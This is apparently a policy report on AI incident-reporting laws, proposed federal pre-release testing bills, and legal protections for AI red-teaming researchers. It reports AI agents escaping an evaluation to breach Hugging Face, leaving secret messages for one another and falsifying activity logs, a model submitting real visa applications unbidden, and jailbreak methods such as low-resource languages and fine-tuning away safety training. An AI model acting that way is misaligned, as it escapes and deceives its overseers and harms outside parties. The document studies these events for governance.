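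Only the provision on deception was left. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the breach might meet parts of it but probably not all. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide this. The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking ability, not deception. The hardest part to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the limited damage at Hugging Face was far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

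At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This is good evidence of deception, and it strengthened the case for a reporting duty. Under the wording "materially increased catastrophic risk", OpenAI could still argue that it had no duty to report, and a developer has to apply that test before anyone outside has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object to this order because a report is meant to produce the information needed to judge the risk.

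New York's and Illinois's definitions are essentially the same as California's. Even if both laws had been in force in July, their 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because it starts only when a developer has a reportable incident.

OpenAI did notify the EU. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that the AI Act itself required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. However, the Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks. California had no comparable category.

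The EU also had an authority, the AI Office, that could follow up. Fischer and Presta report that it judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation of the hack, but the state's reporting system produced nothing to investigate.

After the hack, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. It proposed that the law cover cases in which a model's actions could get past another organization's defences and expose its private data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October, when a model that was meant to fill in a practice government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. Nobody had told the model to do this, but it hadn't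 needed to bypass any security controls.

### GovAI's recommendations

Several proposals would replace these harm thresholds with a broader duty. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which the research organization published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations for the American states and the EU:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
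3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an AI agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbor arrangements that encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and make sure that the industry learns the lessons.

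Lawmakers would need a definition of a near miss, and the federal government now has one. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify, as would an escape that the developer stopped before the agents reached anyone else's computers. A warning would be most useful to other developers at that stage.

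The recommendations on attribution, data and investigation depend on one another. An investigator can't reconstruct an attack if the developer has deleted the logs or the agents have falsified them. Victims may not know whose agent attacked them. Mission Local notes that press reporting connected OpenAI's agents with the May hijacking of a German website only months later. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to agree not to examine how well OpenAI had responded, a question that an investigator appointed under a law could have asked.

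Safe harbors are the most difficult part of the plan. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, would be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Protecting the report from use in court would encourage candor, but might also shield a careless company from lawsuits by the people it harmed. One compromise would protect the report but leave the underlying logs and emails available as evidence. SB 53 gives developers less protection than this, because it exempts incident reports from public records requests but doesn't shield a company from liability for what it reports.

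A wider reporting duty could also overwhelm a small state office with minor events. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the developer has contained the problem. They would also let companies combine less urgent events in periodic reports, and let a regulator adjust the categories by rule as it learns which events matter. New York gives its regulator rulemaking authority, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature.

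### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including by requiring a company to publish a safety framework. Courts are more tolerant of such requirements when the speech is factual and commercial. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring a lawyer's advertisement to disclose that clients who lost might still owe costs. It held that a state could require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law requiring clinics to tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. But it said it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures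 about commercial products.

Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, give developers stronger legal support. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that requiring online businesses to write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful content probably violated the First Amendment. It did not accept that keeping the reports confidential removed the problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism.

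A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it give opinions about risk, because whether a model presents a catastrophic risk is partly a matter of judgment. After *NetChoice*, it might not help the state that the assessment goes privately to an emergency office. The reply is that both Ninth Circuit cases concerned companies' opinions about other people's lawful speech, which the state was in effect pressing the companies to restrict. A network attack, by contrast, is conduct, and testing whether a model can carry one out measures a product's abilities. SB 53 also excludes information in a model's output that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form, which keeps the law further from regulating ideas.

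The objection applies more strongly to some duties than to others. A report that agents broke into a company on a certain date is factual and resembles the accident reports that many industries already file. Auditor access mainly concerns records rather than speech. Frameworks and risk assessments are more vulnerable because the developer has to explain its own judgments. If a court struck those down, the other duties could survive under SB 53's severability clause.

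### Paperwork without safety

Another objection is that companies may produce documents without making their models safer. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing frontier AI and found that it aligned only partially or vaguely with those the analysis selected. It also asks whether regulation centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk.

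The early record in California partly supports this criticism. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had complied and called the relevant language in its own framework ambiguous. The state's justice department would not confirm or deny an investigation. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

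The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also points to a weakness in making companies follow their own frameworks. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and so legally riskier. A developer is also allowed to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Supporters can answer that the change is public, so customers, investors and legislators can object to it. That check works only if they pay attention and have some influence over the company.

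Incident reports have a similar problem. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. Those details wouldn't have shown how hard it was for OpenAI's agents to escape, how the company detected them, or how soon it warned Hugging Face, all of which Arnold and Llerena wanted to know. They propose giving authorities power to investigate and to specify what reports contain. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries of incidents, anonymized and aggregated as required. Because so few companies are covered, it may have to leave out much of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

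Audits are the main reply to the paperwork objection. Before Illinois enacted its law, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers followed their frameworks. The Illinois audit would provide one, and an auditor with access to internal records could settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. An audit would not fix a framework whose requirements were too weak. Legislators would have to do that by setting minimum standards for tests and safeguards, which would be much harder to write and keep current than a duty to publish.

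### Conflicting state rules

The three main state laws for frontier developers are fairly compatible, although developers also complain about having to follow several sets of rules, and Skadden describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws, and describes an emerging common state model. A company can write one framework for all three states, report every incident within 72 hours, and hire an auditor for Illinois.

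The differences between the laws still burden developers, who must register in New York and Illinois, deal with three enforcement authorities, and watch for New York rules that depart from the shared definitions. A more serious conflict could arise if one state required a company to publish what another authority wanted it to keep secret. Legislators could also change each of the three laws separately as they respond to the summer's incidents, and California's is already under pressure to change.

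A federal law could replace the state rules, but even if Congress doesn't override SB 53, developers may be able to meet its incident-reporting requirements by following a federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose to follow the designated standard would violate California law if it failed to meet it. Because guidance documents qualify, even a voluntary federal standard could become binding on that developer. Illinois's engrossed bill has a similar clause, but the federal standard must also require independent audits. A federal law that required incident reports but no audits might therefore simplify reporting in California but leave developers with separate duties in Illinois.

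## The case for compulsory testing before release

California lets a developer publish its risk assessment and release the model on the same day, and incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Supporters of compulsory testing think this is too late for the most capable models. They want the government, or bodies it approves, to test those models before anyone can use them, and they want the government to be able to stop a release.

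Their main argument is that some of the harm would be irreversible. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and no agency can recall a pathogen once it spreads. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes an extreme version of the argument in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He says the companies themselves see a good chance that building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, would end human life, and he compares the attempt to Russian roulette. The case for testing doesn't depend on accepting this, since a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would be reason enough to require it.

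The case for compulsory testing before release is strongest for open models, because a developer can't take back weights it has published. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off users who misuse it, but can't undo the damage they have already done. A test at release would do little about theft, since a thief may take the weights months earlier.

A review is worth having if *p* × *c* × *H* is greater than *D*. *p* is the chance that a model has a dangerous ability that its developer has missed or ignored, *c* is the chance that reviewers find it and get it fixed, *H* is the harm this prevents, and *D* is the cost of delay. Suppose *p* × *c* is one in 100 and *H* is $1 billion, the level of damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The review then saves $10 million on average. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $42 million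 a month, so a 30-day delay to an important model could cost more than $10 million. The case for making every large developer wait therefore depends on much larger harms, such as a pandemic, or on a better chance of catching a dangerous model. A developer would bear most of *D* but only part of *H*, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the company.

### The American AI Security Act

Representative Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk describes a process with six steps:

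1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before a developer first releases a covered model, or deploys it after a substantial modification, it gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA looks for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
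4. The NSA has 30 days, and the bill allows a possible extension of another 30.
5. The developer generally has to implement the NSA's recommendations before it can deploy the model.
6. If the government doesn't finish the review in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

This goes well beyond the voluntary 30-day window in the June order and also covers biology, which the order's benchmark leaves out. Gottheimer denied that he wanted to stop AI. When he announced the bill in September, he said it would help the country "win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

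The fifth step gives the NSA most of its power. Its recommendations could range from adding an extra filter to limiting a model to vetted customers, and a developer that couldn't comply could not release the model. The sixth step favours the developer, because an overworked agency would lose its chance to object.

The bill also applies only at release or deployment, so a review would probably have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model.

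### The other federal proposals

Lawmakers proposed compulsory review before this year's incidents. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. In late 2026, more proposals included a power to block models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

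The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the least prescriptive. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of both development and deployment. Under the July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations and have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The summary in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without California's condition of death or injury. If the bill's text matches the summary, it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

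Trahan published an outline of a revised version of the bill on 19 November. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI does most of the work of developing its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by early December. The revised bill would still not set binding federal safety standards.

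Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, which would address the gap in Gottheimer's bill. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

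Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but independent verification organizations would do the testing. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) compared leaving AI companies to regulate themselves with Congress's failure to regulate social media.

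The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require any testing before release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It might therefore miss the breach that prompted it. A system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so the bill may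 not apply to a new product until long after its launch.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would make it much harder to block a model. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

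| Proposal | Who tests | When | Who can block, and why | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (introduced 10 November) | NSA | Before release and after substantial modification | NSA, if the developer doesn't implement its recommendations; the power lapses at the deadline | No override reported |
| FRONTIER Act (revised outline, 19 November) | Licensed independent verifiers | No licence needed before release | Commerce, if a model is dangerous | Survive |
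| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and before release | Secretary of Commerce, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Survive |
| MONITOR Act (announced 3 December) | Independent verifiers | Before release | The new Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | Survive |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced 23 July) | No required test | After release | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | No override reported |
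| Anthropic's draft (reported 16 October) | The developer, plus registered evaluators | Periodically | A federal judge at Commerce's request, if there is an imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion | Some overridden |

In September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. AP reported on 4 December that Congress still had no clear consensus on what a final bill should include.

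### Staff and security clearances

Gottheimer wants the NSA to run the reviews because he thinks private testers lack the capacity and clearances. He has a point about clearances. To judge whether a model would help a foreign intelligence service break into a power grid, testers may need to know the grid's weaknesses and what the service can already do, much of which is classified. But the government already clears employees of private contractors, so Congress could have it clear approved testers too. The NSA would also need outside help, because it specializes in communications and network security, and the bill would also have it judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

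Capacity is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. It concluded that the less capacity CAISI had, the less the requirement would constrain developers. Gottheimer's bill has the same weakness. But the institute also argued that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

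The number of reviews might be manageable. If the bill covered every model and each review took 30 to 60 days, the NSA would have two to four reviews under way at any time at the recent pace of six new models in three months. Reviews of substantially modified models would add to this, and the total would depend heavily on what Commerce counted as substantial.

Congress has discussed paying for more testers. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, according to FedScoop. That is ten times the center's present budget. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law.

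Legislators also have to decide what happens when testers fall behind. Gottheimer's bill would let developers release models untested. Under a system like the MONITOR Act's, where release needs approval, a shortage of testers would hold up every model, including harmless ones. A compromise would be to let the agency extend a review only if an initial screening finds a specific dangerous ability.

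### Incumbents, rivals and delay

Opponents of licensing often argue that it protects established companies, since large companies can more easily afford lawyers and testing staff. Most federal proposals address this by exempting smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic's June policy framework, the basis for its draft bill, would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a well-funded new company with little revenue.

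A company that has just crossed a threshold would still be at a disadvantage in its first review, because its rivals would already have staff who knew the reviewers and the tests. The objection is much stronger against the charter system that Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington proposed in October. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress itself to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority.

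Delay also has drawbacks when every American developer has to wait. If companies keep releasing models at the recent pace, a 60-day review could use up much of the time before a rival's next model appears. Some developers now say they want a much longer slowdown. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he also wants coordination across the industry and between governments. An American statute could provide only part of that coordination. It couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights abroad. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese models off federal government devices, but private users could still download them.

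Delay could hurt defenders as well. Anthropic arranged early access to Mythos for partners. If the law counted such access as a release, partners would have to wait for the NSA's review before they could start looking for flaws. Congress could avoid this by allowing a small, supervised release during the review.

### Political use of approval

A government that can stop a release can also use that power to punish a company. Anthropic's recent history makes this a practical concern. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February, four months before the directive that made it suspend its newest models. A president with the power to approve releases could block a critic's model and clear a supporter's. If the tests were classified, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the stated reason for a decision was the real one.

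Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI raised this problem when he assessed Anthropic's draft. He thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but acknowledged that those are the easiest powers for a hostile president to abuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Bullock in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was less forgiving, and argued that Anthropic seemed more worried about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

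Anthropic's draft would give a developer strong protection, because a judge would have to agree before Commerce could halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. This would also make the power hard to use before release, since Commerce would have to persuade a judge that catastrophic harm was imminent from a model the public had never used. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading developers had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft's standard is risk rather than past harm, but a developer's lawyers would still have an obvious argument based on that record.

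Gottheimer's deadline offers a different protection, since the NSA couldn't block a model by failing to act. It could still make recommendations that a developer couldn't realistically meet. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court that can handle classified evidence would help. Rejecting all these bills wouldn't remove the danger, because the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June without any of them. A new law would protect developers better only if it limited the use of export controls for this purpose. Otherwise, the government would have two ways to stop a model instead of one.

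### Medicines and aircraft

In May, Kevin Hassett compared AI review to drug approval, which explains part of the appeal of testing before release. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective for its intended use. An aircraft maker has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a design meets detailed safety standards. In both cases the maker has the burden of proof, and the product isn't approved by default if the agency is late to decide. The MONITOR Act comes closest to this model.

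Gottheimer's bill is more like an earlier stage of drug regulation. A company applies to the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and can usually start after 30 days unless the agency objects. This review comes before the drug goes on sale, so the closest AI equivalent would be a check before a developer uses a powerful model internally, as the SAFE AI Act proposes.

The comparison with drug and aircraft regulation fails in several ways. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, whereas people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never planned, and can connect it to new tools after the review. Drug trials measure effects on supervised patients, but a test of an AI model has to anticipate skilled attackers trying to get around its safeguards. Aviation standards draw on decades of accident investigations, while investigators have studied only a few serious AI incidents.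 The FAA can also ground a type of aircraft after a crash, but nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

In aviation, the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and a House committee later criticized the FAA's oversight of Boeing. This supports Gottheimer's preference for government testers, but it also shows that an agency without enough staff may base its approval largely on the company's own work.

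### Stronger state laws

Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should override state laws. A federal ceiling would stop states from requiring more than the federal law does, while a floor would let stronger state laws stay in force. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to setting a ceiling, because it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline changed this to a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

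The technology industry wants a single national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent rules impose especially heavy costs on smaller businesses. His association estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposed a proposal to preempt state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

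Anthropic has moved towards federal preemption of state AI laws. Amodei called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026 the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. The draft bill it circulated in October would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This is consistent with the June statement only if the draft counts as a strong law, which Bullock and Mowshowitz both doubted.

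A federal floor can be difficult to apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose Congress required testing before release but not the annual audit that Illinois requires. If courts compared the laws duty by duty, Illinois could keep its audit. If they compared each law as a whole, they would have to decide whether a test protects people better than an audit, and might strike down the Illinois law.

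Preemption also matters more for approval than for disclosure. A developer can send much the same report to several states, but if federal law set only a minimum, a state could add its own test before release. Because developers usually release a model nationwide, the slowest state could delay the release everywhere. Congress could prevent this by reserving approval for the federal government while leaving states free to require reports and audits.

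Any compromise will need Republican votes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. They will still be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump, who opposes measures that might slow the industry. Offering to preempt state laws might win over some Republicans, but not all. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" when Trahan and Obernolte released their June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

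## The case for protected access for independent security researchers

Under the main federal bills that require testing before release, the government tests a model itself or licenses other bodies to do it. Illinois lets the developer hire its own auditor. Supporters of protected access think that some researchers should be able to test a model without being invited by anyone. At a minimum, they want companies or the law to stop punishing good-faith research on models that the public can already use. A more ambitious proposal would give researchers a right to deeper access, such as access to a model without its safeguards.

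One reason not to rely on government testers is that developers can withdraw access they agreed to give. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to federal vetting because, she argues, a review can't be independent if the companies under review help design it.

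Developers can let invited evaluators see a great deal. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). Security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about the value of this access. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it was better than nothing, but said that six people could not audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The arrangement also did not extend to researchers whom Anthropic hadn't chosen.

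Independent researchers often try things that a small official team would not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in models after release. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages for which models had little training data. Others removed a model's safety training by customizing the model through the developer's own service.

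### Terms of service and suspended accounts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. To find one, a researcher has to keep asking for forbidden things, which looks much like an attack. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many tests of this kind, and let the companies close accounts or sue. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

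An account suspension can end more than one project, because researchers often need the same account for other work. Some therefore choose milder tests, or share what they find only with close contacts. Many prefer open models such as Meta's Llama 2, which they can run on their own computers without risking a ban. As a result, the models that get the most outside scrutiny may be the easiest to study rather than the most dangerous.

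The evidence for this chilling effect is suggestive but limited. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and with other researchers. They acknowledge that these discussions left out people who had decided against such research, so they can't show how many people the threat of suspension deterred.

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and also lets victims sue. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a charging policy from May 2022, tells federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must:

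- access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw;
- work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public;
- use the findings primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

The policy's protection for researchers does not cover someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner. The policy also bars prosecutors from bringing a case solely because someone broke the terms of a web service open to the general public. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account therefore has little reason to fear federal prosecution for the jailbreak alone.

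Once a researcher receives and understands a clear cease-and-desist letter from the company, the department treats further access as unauthorized. The instruction not to prosecute good-faith research would still apply, but the researcher would have to depend on a prosecutor's view of their motives. Defendants cannot enforce the policy in court, and the department can change it without Congress.

The department's definition also fits some AI research poorly. A prompt that makes a model reveal another customer's data exposes a security flaw in the ordinary sense, but one that gets the model to explain how to grow a pathogen may not, since nobody has gained access to anything private. Longpre and colleagues deliberately broadened the definition to cover any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids.

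Companies can still sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the Justice Department's charging policy doesn't affect civil claims, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. The Supreme Court made some of those claims harder to win in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people don't exceed their authorized access merely by misusing information they're allowed to obtain. But a company can still sue for breach of contract when a researcher breaks its terms.

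### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI systems for harmful or biased outputs.

The Librarian refused. The reasons, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were more helpful to researchers than the result. The Register found that the conduct they described probably did not break section 1201 in the first place:

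| What researchers do | The Register's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Open a new account after a ban, or break the terms of a valid one | Not circumvention, because the researcher still supplies valid credentials; hacking the login system would be different |
| Work around limits on how quickly they can send prompts | Probably not circumvention; pausing between requests is closer to complying with the limit |
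| Write jailbreak prompts | Not circumvention, because the system processes them like any other prompt |
| Retrain a model in a way that weakens its safety training | Unlikely to count, partly because harmless retraining can do the same by accident |

The Register concluded that researchers' main problem was the companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption from copyright law wouldn't stop a company from closing an account. She also found little evidence that section 1201 itself had deterred anyone. The artist Reid Southen, for example, studied whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney banned him, and he finished the project by opening two more accounts, which the company also banned. Nobody had shown that Midjourney threatened him with a section 1201 claim.

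Supporters of the exemption thought this standard of proof was too strict. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a coalition that included the industry group Hacking Policy Council, cited an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals described a chilling effect. The coalition added that the office had not required proof of lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters for related exemptions. According to the Federal Register (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, also supported an exemption. It agreed that section 1201 did not cover most of the research but thought some prompts might violate it.

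The Hacking Policy Council nevertheless welcomed the office's reasoning, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The Register limited her findings to the evidence before her, so a court could disagree about a different technique. But together, the copyright decision and the charging policy suggest that contracts and account bans now threaten ordinary jailbreak research more than federal criminal law does.

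### Safeguards that refuse security work

Security researchers also use AI models to test other systems. A penetration tester, hired by an organization to attack its network and report the weaknesses, may ask a model to interpret a scan or write code that proves a flaw is real. A criminal might send the same request, and the model usually can't verify that the tester has permission.

Developers refused many requests from security researchers before any state regulated frontier models. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) argues that the new laws could give developers another reason to refuse. It examines ten bills in seven states, including the enacted laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills create no offense for researchers, but they also lack a safe harbor for authorized research that uses a frontier model.

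States differ on whether their wording about cyberattacks covers authorized security tests. A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", with no exception for tests the target's owner agreed to. California's narrower wording could still include an automated tool that carries out an authorized test without human oversight. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond what the owner authorized, which excludes an authorized test. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states, but notes that it doesn't forbid a developer from treating such a test as misuse.

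No ordinary penetration test approaches the laws' thresholds of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io accepts this and presents the laws' effect on research as an inference. It argues that developers meet their duty by restricting abilities that could lead to a disaster, and that the same abilities are useful in everyday security work. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that any developer refused more requests because of a state law. Some companies now give vetted defenders access to their stronger cyber models, but this doesn't help researchers they haven't approved.

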